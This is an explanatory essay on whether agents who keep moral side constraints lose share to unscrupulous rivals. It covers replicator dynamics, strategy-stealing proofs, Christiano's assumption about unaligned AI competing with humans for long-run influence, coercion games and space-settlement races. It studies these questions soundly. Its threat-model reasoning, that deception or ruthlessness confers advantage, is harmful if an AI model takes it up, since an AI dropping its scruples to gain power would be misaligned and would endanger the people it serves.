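# Do Moral Constraints Lose Out Under Competition?

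## What is a moral side constraint, and why might competition punish it?

A moral side constraint is a rule that forbids a kind of act, whatever good the act might do. Most people hold a few such rules, against murder or torture for instance, and some firms, states and religious communities hold stricter ones about lying, weapons or trade. Philosophers mostly ask whether such rules are right. Another question is whether those who keep them lose some of their share of the world's wealth, population and influence to rivals who do not, how fast that happens, and what can make up for it.

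Suppose two grain merchants on the same river have the same money, the same boats and the same wish to get rich. The only difference is that one of them will not lie about the condition of the grain. Each puts all his capital into grain once a year. A sound cargo bought for 100 sells for 106, but one cargo in ten gets damp on the way. The honest merchant sells a damp cargo as animal feed for 86, while the other passes it off as sound and gets 106. On average, the liar earns 6 on every 100 and the honest merchant earns 4.

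The figures are invented, and they leave out what buyers do once they catch the liar. But they illustrate how a small loss of sales can greatly reduce growth when margins are thin. By refusing to lie, the honest merchant gives up only about 2 percent of his takings, but his profit falls by a third.

### Constraints and goals

The term "side constraint" comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick treats the rights of others as limits on what a person may do in pursuit of any aim. An agent with a goal G and a constraint C rules out the acts that violate C, then picks the remaining act that best serves G.

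Having a side constraint is different from aiming for as few violations as possible. Nozick calls that aim a "utilitarianism of rights", because it keeps the structure of utilitarianism (do whatever produces the best total) but minimizes violations instead of maximizing happiness. In his example, a mob enraged by a crime is burning and killing its way through part of a town, and punishing a man known to be innocent would calm it. An agent who aims for the fewest violations should punish him, but an agent with a side constraint against punishing the innocent may not, even though the mob will go on to do worse.

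On Portmore's even stricter reading in *Consequentializing Constraints* (2021), a side constraint forbids an act even when the agent's aim is to commit fewer such acts himself, so a merchant may not lie today to avoid telling ten lies next year.

Many philosophers find it odd that a constraint can forbid one murder that would prevent two. *The Paradox of Deontology* (Bruns 2021) discusses this puzzle (deontology is the family of moral theories on which some acts are wrong even when their results are good). Nozick's answer is that each person has only one life, which others may not use for their own ends without that person's consent. Whether or not this answer succeeds, the feature it tries to explain matters for competition. A merchant whose goal was to have the fewest lies told on the river could lie for ten years, drive the other liar out of business, and trade honestly ever after. A merchant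 constrained not to lie couldn't do this, because the constraint applies during the contest, whereas the goal is deferrable, meaning that it can wait until the contest is over. This is the main reason to doubt the strategy-stealing assumption for scrupulous agents. The assumption is that any method one group uses to gain long-run influence has an equally effective analogue for an equally large group with other values.

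A constraint does not disadvantage its holder when the best available act is also permitted. With nine cargoes out of ten, the honest merchant does exactly what the liar does. Economists say a constraint "binds" only when lifting it would change the choice. The holder then loses the difference in value between the best available act and the best permitted one. With a damp cargo, lying is worth 106 to the merchant and honesty 86, so he loses 20. Since one cargo in ten is damp, his average loss is 2 per cargo. If buyers opened every sack before paying, lying would earn nothing and the rule would not disadvantage him. The size of the loss matters as well as its frequency, because a rule that binds once in a century can still ruin its holder if that one occasion is a war.

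### Absolute and weighted constraints

Nozick hoped largely to avoid the question of whether side constraints are absolute or may give way to prevent what he calls "catastrophic moral horror". Absolutists follow Kant, who endorsed the saying that justice should be done though the world perish. Threshold deontologists hold that a constraint has full force until the consequences of keeping it become dire enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) gives an example in which a person may not torture an innocent to save two others but may do so to save a thousand, if the threshold lies somewhere between. Some versions set one threshold for every rule, and others raise it for more serious wrongs. Portmore works through a version in which an agent may take a chance *n* of murdering someone only if doing so saves at least *n* × 1,000 lives. Spinning a wheel that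 has an even chance of killing a bystander would then be permissible only if it saved at least 500 lives.

These are all weighted constraints, which count heavily against an act without always ruling it out. A merchant who puts a weight of 30 on a lie will not lie for a gain of 20 but will for a gain of 50. One can try to write an absolute constraint the same way, with an infinite weight. Nozick thought this a gimmick, since the infinite weight would have to apply only to the agent's own violations.

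Under competition, a finite weight limits how much an agent can lose on any one occasion. The merchant with the weight of 30 never gives up more than 30 at a time, while an absolutist may have to give up everything. But the weight doesn't limit the total loss. If honesty about damp cargo costs the merchant 20 every year, no single loss is large enough for the rule to give way, and the losses add up. He could instead count the whole future of his trade as the stake in each lie, but then nearly every lie would pass the threshold and the constraint would rule out little. A general objection to thresholds is that nobody can explain why the line should fall at a thousand lives and not at nine hundred. The objection is stronger here because the agent also has to decide what counts as one occasion.

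### Share, growth and selection

An agent's share is the fraction of all resources, population or influence that it holds. A value's share is the total share of the agents who hold that value. Growth is the rate at which holdings increase. Selection is any change in shares caused by differences in growth or survival.

A share is a fraction, and a fraction grows at the rate of its numerator minus the rate of its denominator. The denominator here is the total, which grows at the average rate of all the types in it, each counted in proportion to its share. So a type's share grows at the type's own growth rate minus the average. Evolutionary game theorists call this the replicator equation. If *x* is the share of a type, *g* its growth rate and *ḡ* the average growth rate, then

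d*x*/d*t* = *x* (*g* − *ḡ*).

Suppose the two merchants hold half the river trade each. The honest one grows at 4 percent, the liar at 6 percent, and the average is 5 percent. The honest merchant's share then shrinks by 1 percent of itself a year, from 50 percent of the trade to about 49.5 percent. With only two types, where the scrupulous type has share *x* and grows more slowly by a handicap *h*, the rule simplifies to

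d*x*/d*t* = −*h* *x* (1 − *x*).

Only differences count in these formulas. The honest merchant gets 4 percent richer each year while his share falls, so someone can lose share while doing well in every other sense. A loss that falls equally on everybody also cancels out. Two equal states in an arms race may both grow poorer while their shares stay the same. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, distinguishes this kind of waste from a contest in which one set of values gains on another. All parties to a wasteful race would prefer to stop it, so they have a reason to agree to do so. The liar on the river has no such reason, because he gains the share that the honest merchant loses.

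Growth rates also need not stay fixed. Lying may be very profitable when most sellers are honest and buyers are trusting, but much less so when lying is common. In that case, *h* changes as the shares change.

### What a constraint can cost

Carlsmith describes the general worry as follows. Power wins competitions, and power differs from goodness, so perhaps every chance to give up some goodness for power improves the odds of winning. The merchant example supports a narrower claim, that honesty puts merchants at a disadvantage only when it rules out something they would otherwise do. That disadvantage can mean slower growth, greater vulnerability or weaker bargaining.

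The merchant is an example of slower growth. Carlsmith gives an extreme example from the far future, in which civilisations race to settle the galaxies. He imagines "locust-like" agents, who care only about growing and consuming as fast as possible and burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one perhaps 1 percent faster. Anyone who wants the galaxy for some other purpose, good or bad, will refuse to do this and may fall behind.

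Greater vulnerability means that a rival can more easily take or destroy what the agent has. For example, a state that will never strike first gives its enemy the chance to do so. Carlsmith also mentions agents whose values oblige them to protect fragile human bodies, a weakness that a rival without that obligation does not have. This vulnerability may not show up in growth figures, because an agent can keep pace with its rivals for fifty years and then lose everything in the next.

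A moral constraint weakens a party's bargaining position when it rules out the party's best fallback, because what each side gets from a deal depends on what it could get without one. Suppose two parties are dividing 100. If talks fail, one of them could get 40 through a forbidden act or 20 by permitted means, and the other would get 20 in either case. If each party receives its fallback and they split the rest equally, the first party gets 60 if it is willing to commit the act and 50 if it is known to refuse. Refusing leaves it 10 worse off, even though the act never takes place in either case.

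### How a scrupulous value disappears

Suppose that after some generations almost nobody on the river sells grain honestly. This could have happened in three ways. Rivals may have outgrown the honest merchants, leaving them a negligible share of the trade. Rivals may have conquered them by seizing their boats or deliberately ruining them. Or the honest merchants or their heirs may have given up the rule. In that case every family and firm may survive, so a count of surviving firms or states would show no loss.

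If unscrupulous rivals seize a fraction *s* of the scrupulous holdings each year, and a fraction *a* of those holdings passes to people who have abandoned the rule, and nothing is destroyed on the way, the formula becomes

d*x*/d*t* = −*h* *x* (1 − *x*) − *s* *x* − *a* *x*.

When honest merchants make up 50 percent of the population, a growth handicap of 2 points lowers their share by half a percentage point a year, and a 2 percent rate of abandonment lowers it by a full point. At 90 percent, the handicap lowers their share by less than 0.2 points, because there are few liars to outgrow them, while abandonment lowers it by 1.8. When nearly everyone keeps the rule, the more urgent danger is therefore that members stop keeping it. Growth differences also work gradually and in this formula never reduce a share to zero, whereas a single conquest can.

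The three processes reinforce one another. A merchant who has fallen far behind is easier to ruin, and his children may be tempted to abandon his rule when they see that their neighbours are richer. Preventing abandonment also costs money. Carlsmith points out that some agents may not care what their successors value, and so save whatever others spend on keeping values intact. An agent that teaches its rule carefully to each generation may thus lower *a* but raise *h*.

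### When a constraint helps

The replicator equation does not require *h* to be positive. A rule that wins customers, allies or trust makes its holder grow faster, and a known inability to cheat can be a useful commitment. For example, Nozick's own book describes a society without a state, where private agencies sell protection. Customers want their disputes settled without violence, so agencies have an interest in agreeing on common procedures. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, an agency that stays outside such agreements is at a "huge competitive disadvantage", so agencies must accept limits on the use of force to stay in business.

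There is also no single ranking of competitors. In Carlsmith's example, a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. A could also beat B and B beat C, yet C beat A. A rule that makes a competitor lose share to one rival may help it gain share against another. Carlsmith is cautious about the historical record for a similar reason. Liberal societies have competed well for about a hundred years, but that record covers only a small sample of the political strategies that somebody might try.

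So the sign and size of the handicap are open questions that have to be answered case by case. If a scrupulous agent can reach the same position by permitted means, *h* is zero. If it cannot, it matters how much a small *h* takes away over decades or millennia, and whether a good reputation makes up for the loss. There is historical evidence of how much refusals have set back states, firms and human groups. There is much less evidence about refusals that may matter later, such as refusing to seize unclaimed resources in space or to create servile digital minds (minds that run as software and can be copied). It is also unclear whether an agent can keep its rule and let others do the forbidden work. Finally, a coalition might impose the rule on every competitor, and a handicap that all of them share equally drops out of the formula.

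## Why can a scrupulous agent not simply copy an unscrupulous rival?

When a competitor finds a better method, the usual response is to copy it. If the lying merchant on the river does well because he buys early and owns faster boats, the honest one can do the same. Mathematicians have a proof technique based on this idea, called strategy-stealing. Some writers on the long-run future have used it to argue that a group's values need not affect how much power it ends up with. Moral constraints are a problem for that argument because they forbid copying some methods.

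### Stealing a strategy on a board

In the game of Hex, two players take turns colouring the cells of a symmetric board made of hexagons. Red wins by joining the top of the board to the bottom with an unbroken path, and Blue wins by joining the left side to the right. The game cannot end in a draw. The mathematician John Nash noticed that the first player must have a winning strategy.

Bodwin and Grossman (2019), in *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive*, sketch the proof that the first player can force a win in Hex. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could then colour any cell at random and follow that strategy as if he were the second player. If it ever called for the cell he had already coloured, he would colour another one at random. An extra cell never hurts in Hex, so he would win. But the two players cannot both win, so the second player has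 no such strategy. Since one of them must be able to force a win, it is the first.

The proof relies on both players having the same moves available. A small game of Chomp, which Bodwin and Grossman also discuss, can show what happens when they don't. The board is a bar of chocolate with poison in the top right square. Players take turns choosing a square and eating it, along with any squares left below it and to its left, and whoever eats the poison loses. On a two-by-two bar, the first player wins by eating only the bottom left square. That leaves one harmless square to the left of the poison and one below it. The second player eats one of them, the first player eats the other, and the second player has to eat the poison.

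Now suppose the first player, who could otherwise force a win, has vowed never to take the bottom left square by itself. Apart from eating the poison, he can only take the whole left column or the whole bottom row. Either move leaves one harmless square, which the second player eats, leaving the first player with the poison. If he had instead vowed never to open with the left column, he could still have forced a win, because he didn't need that move.

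Nash's proof also doesn't tell the first player which cell to colour. Bodwin and Grossman prove that in two broad classes of games, one including Hex and the other Chomp, finding a winning first move is PSPACE-hard in the general case. Roughly, this means that nobody expects any method to find one in reasonable time on every large board, although particular games may be easy. Outside mathematics, a competitor can't copy a strategy just because a proof shows that one exists. It has to see and understand what its rival is doing, and be willing to do the same.

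### Stealing a share

Nash's argument is about who wins. *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*, by Jessica Taylor, gives a version for contests over shares. In a unit-sum game, each player chooses an action and the rules divide a total of 1 among the players, with no share below zero. The game is symmetric if any two players who swap actions also swap shares, so that shares depend on what the players do and not on who they are. Shares may also depend on an unknown fact about the world, such as the weather.

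Suppose 75 of 100 players belong to one coalition and 25 to another. Taylor proves that the larger coalition can secure an expected three quarters of the total, whatever the unknown fact is. The larger coalition splits into three groups of 25. Each group learns how the rival 25 choose their actions and chooses its own in the same way, independently of the other groups. All four groups then behave alike, so by symmetry each expects a quarter of the total, and the coalition's three groups together expect three quarters. In general, for any whole number *k* above 1, a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players can get at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the expected total.

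This guarantees the coalition only a share in proportion to its numbers, and the coalition has to know its rivals' policy to copy it. The proof is also weakest when the groups don't divide evenly. A reader of Taylor's post pointed out that a majority may then get less than its proportional share.

For example, suppose five players each pick red or blue. Everyone who picked the more popular colour pays a dollar into a pot, and those who picked the other colour share the pot. Two players who agree to pick different colours always beat the other three. If the three all pick blue, the pair pays $1 and wins $4. If they split two and one, the pair pays $1 and wins $1.50. The three cannot copy the pair, because one of them is always left over.

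Even an agent with no scruples can't count on copying to protect it from a majority that acts together. Taylor describes a game in which each player names a number and those who name the most popular number share everything. If there are 100 numbers, 51 players out of 100 can secretly agree on one at random, and each outsider then has only a 1 percent chance of naming it.

Taylor adds that in the real world the best action depends on the agent's situation. A hill farmer gains nothing by copying the rice growers in the valley and flooding his fields. He needs to copy their general method of turning a piece of land into food, and it isn't obvious how to infer that from what they do.

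### Christiano's assumption

Paul Christiano (2019) applied this reasoning to artificial intelligence in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. He supposed that unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with what humans want, controls 1 percent of the world's resources and humans control the other 99 percent. The humans could then be divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group gathers influence as effectively as the AI does, by symmetry humans should end up with about 99 percent of the influence over the long-run future.

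Christiano needs the strategy-stealing assumption to reach this conclusion. He states it in terms of flexible influence, which is influence that its holders can decide how to use later. The assumption works very well for goals that can be put off. A group that wants to fill the universe with paperclips and a group that wants to fill it with happy people can mine the same asteroids in the same way for a thousand years, and differ only in what they build in the end.

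The computer engineer Wei Dai objected in the comments that this was less an assumption than a goal, since the useful work was in trying to make it true. Christiano replied that he meant something to assume for the sake of argument, and that he would welcome a better name for the research goal. Most of his post is about how the assumption could fail. Besides scruples, he considers that rivals may have goals that are easier to build into AIs and institutions because success is easy to check, or simple goals that are easier to coordinate around. He also considers that values may drift, that rivals may harm or persuade humans, and that rivals may gain by threatening destruction or running risks that others avoid.

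Scruples come last on the list, under "Other preferences". People care about many things besides their influence over the distant future, and they spend resources accordingly. Suppose an AI has 1 percent of all resources and spends everything on gaining long-run influence, while humans have the other 99 percent and spend only a tenth of it that way. The AI then gets about 9 percent of the influence instead of 1 percent. Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage, as if humans had started with a smaller share, and thinks the contest then continues as before. Dai found this too glib. He wasn't sure the advantage would come only once, and he thought even one such loss could deprive humanity of much of the value of the future.

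But treating a scruple as a smaller stake leaves out preferences about how to acquire resources. Christiano grants that people may have such preferences, and that an agent without them could pull ahead. He thinks strong preferences of this kind would probably break the assumption, unless the majority can agree to suppress anyone unscrupulous. He still expects the effect to be small, because most of what people want in the short run is compatible with defending themselves and accumulating resources. This expectation is a judgement about the world and doesn't follow from the symmetry argument.

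### How a ban breaks the symmetry

Taylor's proof has each human group adopt the AI's policy. Suppose that the AI's best policy includes deceiving its trading partners, and that all 99 human groups refuse to deceive anyone. Those groups then have to adopt some other policy. The rules of the game are still symmetric, and any human group that started deceiving people would get the same share as the AI. But symmetry ensures equal shares only among groups that behave alike, and no human group now behaves like the AI. The proof therefore no longer guarantees the humans a minimum share.

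How far the majority falls below 99 percent depends on how much the forbidden act helps. For illustration, let each group's share be proportional to how effective its methods are, and let the best permitted methods count as 1. If deception raises the AI's effectiveness to 1.1, its share rises from 1 percent to about 1.1 percent. If deception doubles its effectiveness, its share rises to about 2 percent. Either change has little effect on the majority. But with 50 deceiving groups against 50 honest ones, the same 10 percent advantage gives the deceivers about 52.4 percent, a gain of more than two percentage points in one round.

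Unlike a smaller stake, a moral ban restricts an agent again in every round. People who spent too much on the present can start to save and then use what they have left to compete on equal terms, but someone who refuses to deceive still has to compete without deception in each later round.

The strategy-stealing assumption, however, requires only an analogous strategy that gains a similar amount of influence, not a copy of the rival's exact acts. A state that refuses to assassinate foreign generals may do just as well by bribing them or building better fortresses. So the ban undermines the argument only if every permitted substitute is noticeably worse.

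### Waste and weakness

In his 2025 talk, Carlsmith places moral constraints among the failures of strategy-stealing. He distinguishes these from what he calls negative-sum dynamics, which are wasteful races, such as arms races, that every participant would prefer to stop. Rivals can end such a race by agreeing on limits and finding a way to enforce them, though this is often hard even when they all want a deal. Carlsmith is optimistic that many races can end this way, partly because better technology may make it easier to commit to an agreement.

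When strategy-stealing fails, an agent is at a disadvantage because of what it values, and that disadvantage can remain after the rivals have eliminated all waste. Carlsmith compares this to stories in which the villain is willing to do the bad thing and the hero isn't. He distinguishes it from the technical problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. Solving that problem would not remove the disadvantage, because an AI that faithfully served scrupulous people would have their scruples.

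Whether coordination helps depends on what the rival wants. An agent that wants galaxies in order to make paperclips would rather not burn them on the way, so it has a reason to accept a speed limit. Carlsmith's locust-like agents have no such reason, because they want the burning itself. In an arms race, they would be happy to build the weapons. Carlsmith compares making concessions to such agents with cooperating with a program that always defects.

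The lying merchant is easier to deal with than a locust. He wants money and doesn't care about lying itself, so the honest merchant could pay him to stop. With the figures from the river, lying raises his profit from 4 to 6 on every 100 of capital, so he would need a payment of 2. The liar would then still earn 6, but the honest merchant, if he has the same capital, would earn only 2. The lying would stop, but the honest merchant's share of the river trade would fall twice as fast as if he had left the liar alone. The deal would preserve his share only if somebody else paid, such as the buyers, who lose 20 on every damp cargo they take for a sound one, or if he could offer something worth 2 to the liar at almost no cost to himself.

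In the discussion after the talk, a listener asked whether these failures might just as easily favour good values, since bad agents may also refuse to do certain things. Carlsmith partly agreed. To show that the assumption fails, he can pick whichever rival does best against a given set of values. It would be very surprising if no conceivable rival had an advantage, but actual rivals may have handicaps of their own. A scrupulous state may be at no disadvantage against an enemy whose religion forbids fighting on certain days. Carlsmith still thought that constraints were a reason to worry whoever the rival is, because winning might require a good deal of ruthlessness. He also sees a slow pressure towards locust-like values, because an agent that begins to want power for its own sake may gain an edge over one that wants it for something else. Competition could therefore produce such agents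 even if nobody set out to become one.

### Rivals who can destroy the prize

Regardless of anyone's scruples, the symmetry argument also requires a fixed total, so that whatever one side loses the other gains. Dai constructed a small game to show how much can go wrong when the total isn't fixed. Two players, A and B, compete for a prize that at most one of them can win, and they value the outcomes as follows.

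| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

A wants to win but would accept a win by B. B considers a win by A as bad as no winner. A moves first and can press a button, surrender or pass. Pressing the button ends the game, with a 60 percent chance that A wins and a 40 percent chance that both lose. Surrendering gives B the prize. If A passes, B gets the same three choices, and pressing the button now gives B a 60 percent chance of winning. If both pass, each has a 50 percent chance of winning.

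If B gets a turn, pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to it, passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and surrendering is worth 0, so B will press. A can work this out in advance. A can expect 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 from pressing, 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from passing, because B will then press, and a certain 2 from surrendering. So A surrenders, even though it moves first and has the same button as B.

A is free to press the button and copy B's ruthlessness. It gives up because it cares what happens if both lose. If A valued B's victory at less than 1.8, A would press, and B would face a 40 percent chance of ruin and no chance of winning. So the side that cares more about avoiding disaster is easier to coerce, with or without side constraints. Nobody presses the button, and no other result would be better for both players. An agreement to avoid disaster would leave A in the same position.

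Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, accepts that the game isn't unit-sum but doubts that the long-run future closely resembles that game. He thinks that if people had almost entirely solved AI alignment, those who care mainly about the far future would be competing mostly for long-run resources, whose total is roughly fixed. He allows for a few exceptions, such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical physical catastrophe that could destroy everything within reach. He also notes that copying a rival can be unpleasant, and might mean living in a bunker to be safe from engineered diseases.

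Dai answered that a race to settle space could use up much of what the racers were competing for, and that a less altruistic side could make threats of mutual destruction that its opponent couldn't match. Greenblatt thought the rivals would probably reach a bargain, and that sending probes at close to top speed would take only a tiny fraction of anyone's resources. But he said he had not looked into this seriously and might be totally wrong. The two disagree mainly about physics and which values future rivals will hold. Greenblatt did not object to the logic of the button game.

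### What a single ban costs

When agents compete to grow, how much a scruple slows an agent depends on the other strategies available to it. Suppose an agent can grow by 5 percent a year through raiding, 4 percent through trade or 2 percent through farming. An agent with no scruples raids. One that refuses to raid will trade instead and grow 1 percentage point less. One that refuses to trade, perhaps because it thinks all profit sinful, but is willing to raid still grows by 5 percent, so its refusal does not slow it.

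An agent can lose more from several scruples together than the sum of what it loses from each one alone. An agent that gives up only raiding loses 1 point and one that gives up only trade loses nothing, but an agent that gives up both has to farm, and loses 3. A long moral code can therefore be a serious disadvantage even if each rule in it looks minor on its own, especially if the rules forbid close substitutes for one another.

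New methods can also change how much a scruple lowers returns. If a new form of piracy yields 8 percent, the refusal to raid, assuming it covers piracy too, lowers the return by 4 points instead of 1. If trade improves to yield 5 percent, the refusal makes no difference. Christiano expects scruples to matter little, which amounts to guessing that the best permitted method will usually stay close to the best method overall. In Carlsmith's race between galaxies, the gap is perhaps 1 percent in speed. A gap that small may be harmless in a short contest, but his race could last a very long time.

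## How much does a small growth handicap cost in the long run?

How much a growth handicap matters depends on how long growth continues. If growth continued forever, any lasting handicap would push its holder's share towards zero. But the matter and energy within reach are finite, which limits total growth.

### Two groups growing at different rates

Suppose an unconstrained group grows at a rate *g* and a constrained group at *g* − *h*. After *T* years the unconstrained group has multiplied its holdings by e^(*gT*) and the constrained group by e^((*g* − *h*)*T*). To compare them, divide the constrained group's holdings by the unconstrained group's. This ratio is the constrained group's odds. Odds of 1 mean a share of one half, and odds of 1/3 mean a share of one quarter. The growth that both groups have in common cancels out, leaving

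odds after *T* years = starting odds × e^(−*hT*).

The honest merchant on the river grows 2 percentage points a year more slowly than his rivals, so the ratio of his trade to theirs halves about every 35 years. If he starts with half the trade, he has a third of it after 35 years and about 12 percent after a century. With a handicap of a tenth of a point, the ratio would take nearly 700 years to halve.

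### A race with an end

Now suppose the race ends when the unconstrained group has grown by a factor *R* and nothing unclaimed remains. That takes ln(*R*)/*g* years. Putting this time into the formula gives

final odds = starting odds × *R*^(−*h*/*g*).

The constrained group's final share depends on the ratio *h*/*g*, the fraction of its growth that it gives up, and not on how long the growth takes. A group that grows at 2.97 percent while its rival grows at 3 percent ends with the same share as one that grows at 29.7 percent against a rival's 30 percent, although the faster growth finishes in about 100 years instead of 1,000.

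A rough value for *R* is the ratio of the Sun's total output to the power people use today, about 20 trillion watts. That ratio is roughly 10^13, or about 43 doublings. The table shows what the constrained group holds after that much growth, from an equal start and from a start with 99 percent of everything, as in Christiano's example of humans facing an unaligned AI.

| Growth given up (*h*/*g*) | Final share, starting from 50% | Final share, starting from 99% |
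|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 49% | 99% |
| 1% | 43% | 98.7% |
| 5% | 18% | 96% |
| 10% | 5% | 83% |
| 20% | 0.25% | 20% |
| 50% | 0.00003% | 0.003% |

A group that starts the same size as its rival can tolerate giving up a hundredth of its growth over this span, but giving up a tenth would nearly ruin it. The honest merchant, who gives up a third, would end with about one part in 20,000 of the total. A group that starts with a large majority can give up more, but only up to a point, because its head start is a fixed advantage while the handicap compounds.

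The table assumes that a scruple always reduces growth by the same fraction. It might instead reduce growth by a fixed number of percentage points, perhaps because keeping it takes a set share of income each year. The proportional handicap would then be smaller when growth is faster. Losing 1 point out of 3 is a severe handicap, but a group that started level and lost 1 point out of 30 would be left with about 27 percent.

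### Costs paid once

When growth is exponential, a one-off loss does not compound. If one of two equal groups gives up a tenth of its holdings to keep a rule, and then grows as fast as the other, it keeps about 47 percent of their combined holdings however long they compete. If it gave up half, it would keep a third. A growth handicap of only 2.3 percent would do as much damage as losing half by the time the groups' energy use reached the Sun's output. Delay is also a one-off loss, and at 3 percent growth a year's pause lowers a group's odds by about 3 percent.

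Delay costs much more if growth speeds up as economies get larger. Tom Davidson examines this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), written for a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. If machines could do all the work, more output would pay for more workers, who would produce more output. In his simplest model, an economy that starts with output *Y*₀ produces

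*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *k* is a constant. Here the growth rate rises in proportion to output, so a larger economy also grows faster. Output would become infinite at a definite date, which no real economy could manage, but the approach to that date shows what a delay does.

Suppose two equal economies are growing at an accelerating rate that would make their output infinite in 30 years, and one pauses for a year for moral reasons. Its rival will be twice as large a year before reaching that date, and about eleven times as large five weeks before. If growth were steady instead, the economy that paused would be permanently smaller by about 3 percent.

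The model leaves out trade and copying, and Davidson thinks both matter. Countries that trade freely grow as one economy, so a single country could outgrow a trading bloc of all the others only if it had more than half of world output. Laggards can also copy what leaders invent. Davidson thinks a leader could stop this only with a large and well-coordinated effort, and he is least sure about this part of his argument. A LessWrong commenter on the essay expected far fewer leaks once AIs do the secret research, and thought a head start of years, or maybe months, could then let even a small nation outgrow the rest, as long as nobody attacked it. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much. If they are right, a scrupulous pause sets a country back about as much as the exponential formula implies.

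### Racing for the stars

Exponential growth can't continue for long beyond the solar system. No ship can outrun light, so the volume of space that settlers can reach grows only with the cube of their travel time. In that phase, a handicap mainly makes settlers travel more slowly or start later.

In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, the economist Robin Hanson works out who would lead such a race. He assumes that technology has stopped improving and that everyone has it. Useful resources lie in scattered "oases", such as stars, and no government can control settlers who are far enough away. Each colony grows until it can launch "seeds" towards new oases. Over many generations, colonists who use slower methods fall behind, so those at the leading edge all behave in nearly the same way. They use almost no resources on luxuries and don't care what happens to an oasis once their seeds have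 left it.

But in Hanson's model, a colony that has fallen far behind the frontier has little chance of catching up, so its owners can divert a tiny fraction of their resources to staying put and still compete at the frontier for a long time. Selection works only weakly against this. Settled oases also take fewer resources to defend than to conquer. Long after the frontier has passed, the mix of inhabitants therefore depends on which types of colonist were there and how often each type left somebody behind. Colonists who care only about the frontier might win the race and leave nobody to live on the territory behind them. Others might then inherit poor territory, since Hanson expects the frontier colonists to have used up the best resources.

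Hanson's forecast is conditional. He gives at least a 5 percent chance that his assumptions fit at least 5 percent of our descendants a million years from now. The argument also requires that settlers pass on their values reliably, differ enough to begin with, and compete for enough generations.

Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that this selection would not have enough room to do much harm. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations expanding at about the same time into an otherwise empty universe. One wants to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives, and the other wants only to spread as fast as possible. He called the second kind Locusts, a name Carlsmith later used too. Shulman expected the two to be almost equally competitive, because the first civilisation can also race at nearly full speed to the farthest reachable galaxies and create happy lives afterwards.

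Shulman based his estimate on self-replicating probes, each of which needs an AI to run it and large stores of astronomical and technical data. An instruction to create good lives later, or simply to obey orders that follow behind the frontier, might add a billionth to those data. The data may be only a small part of the probe's mass, which also includes engines, fuel, shielding and machinery. Shulman therefore supposed that the instruction might slow travel by about a trillionth. After 10 billion light years, a civilisation whose probes carried the instruction would be a hundredth of a light year behind, much less than the random delays from collisions or uneven distances between stars.

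Even a speed advantage of one trillionth would be decisive in an endless universe, because the faster probes would eventually surround the slower ones. If the two civilisations started 10 light years apart, the faster probes would have to travel 10 trillion light years before their lead matched that distance. The expansion of the universe prevents this, since distant galaxies are receding and probes can only ever reach those within a few billion light years. Shulman added that digital copies with error correction would preserve their instructions far more faithfully than genes do, so the probes' descendants could keep their original goals.

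Shulman's figures are guesses, though his argument leaves some room for error. A penalty a thousand times larger would put the kinder civilisation 10 light years behind after travelling 10 billion, which is no more than the original distance between the two. But Carlsmith's illustrative 1 percent would put it 100 million light years behind. Shulman's figure is the burden of carrying an extra instruction, while Carlsmith's is the gain from burning galaxies for speed. Shulman thought the kinder civilisation would match such burning early on, whenever doing so left more resources to turn into good lives in the end, and would stop as the last unclaimed regions filled up. The loss then depends on how much extra speed the Locusts can gain from resources that only they are willing to burn.

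Separate starting points also help Shulman's case. The philosopher William MacAskill estimates in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. If two groups share one Sun, the group that launches first might arrive first almost everywhere. A group that waited a year to settle its moral doubts would then lose most of the unclaimed territory, even if its ships were just as fast. The first arrival might not be able to keep everything, though, and Davidson leaves open whether claiming space would be winner-takes-all.

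In a comment, Hanson largely agreed with Shulman that those who control a large part of the frontier at the start can control a large part of what is left at the end, if they compete as hard as everyone else and use an oasis only after it has fallen too far behind to affect the race. He warned that this takes great foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

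### What cannot wait

Jim Buhler (2023), in *Why we may expect our successors not to care about suffering*, accepts that wanting to create happiness may be only a small handicap in such a race, but argues that wanting to avoid suffering is a larger one. He compares a humane group, who like pleasure and dislike suffering, with a group who like pleasure and dislike nothing. If the humane group expanded carelessly, it would expect to cause some suffering for every ten units of value it produced. Buhler calls this ratio its disvalue penalty. The other group's penalty is zero. The humane group will therefore spend time and resources on caution, or may decide not to expand at all, so the other group will tend to win more territory. Buhler calls this selection effect the "upside-focused colonist curse".

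The obvious reply is Shulman's, that the humane group can expand now and deal with suffering later. Buhler thinks that several tasks can't wait:

- A group has to prepare for conflicts with other civilisations before it meets them.
- Suffering may occur in the simulations and worker programs that make expansion efficient, so the group has to decide beforehand whether to use them.
- It has to guard early against drift in its own values and against sabotage, because a project to create happy minds that goes slightly wrong might create miserable ones.

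He adds that people who worry about suffering today are often sceptical about settling space, and may mind suffering they cause more than suffering they fail to prevent.

Planning for conflict takes time before departure, so it mostly delays the launch. The delay may matter little when growth is steady, but a lot when growth is accelerating or when the first to launch can claim nearly everything. Refusing to use worker programs that suffer is a handicap that recurs with every new colony. If refusing cut the humane group's growth rate by a tenth, and the group started level with its rival, it would end with about 5 percent of the resources after the rival had grown by a factor of 10^13. Protecting values against drift takes some resources at each stage, but error correction might keep the amount small.

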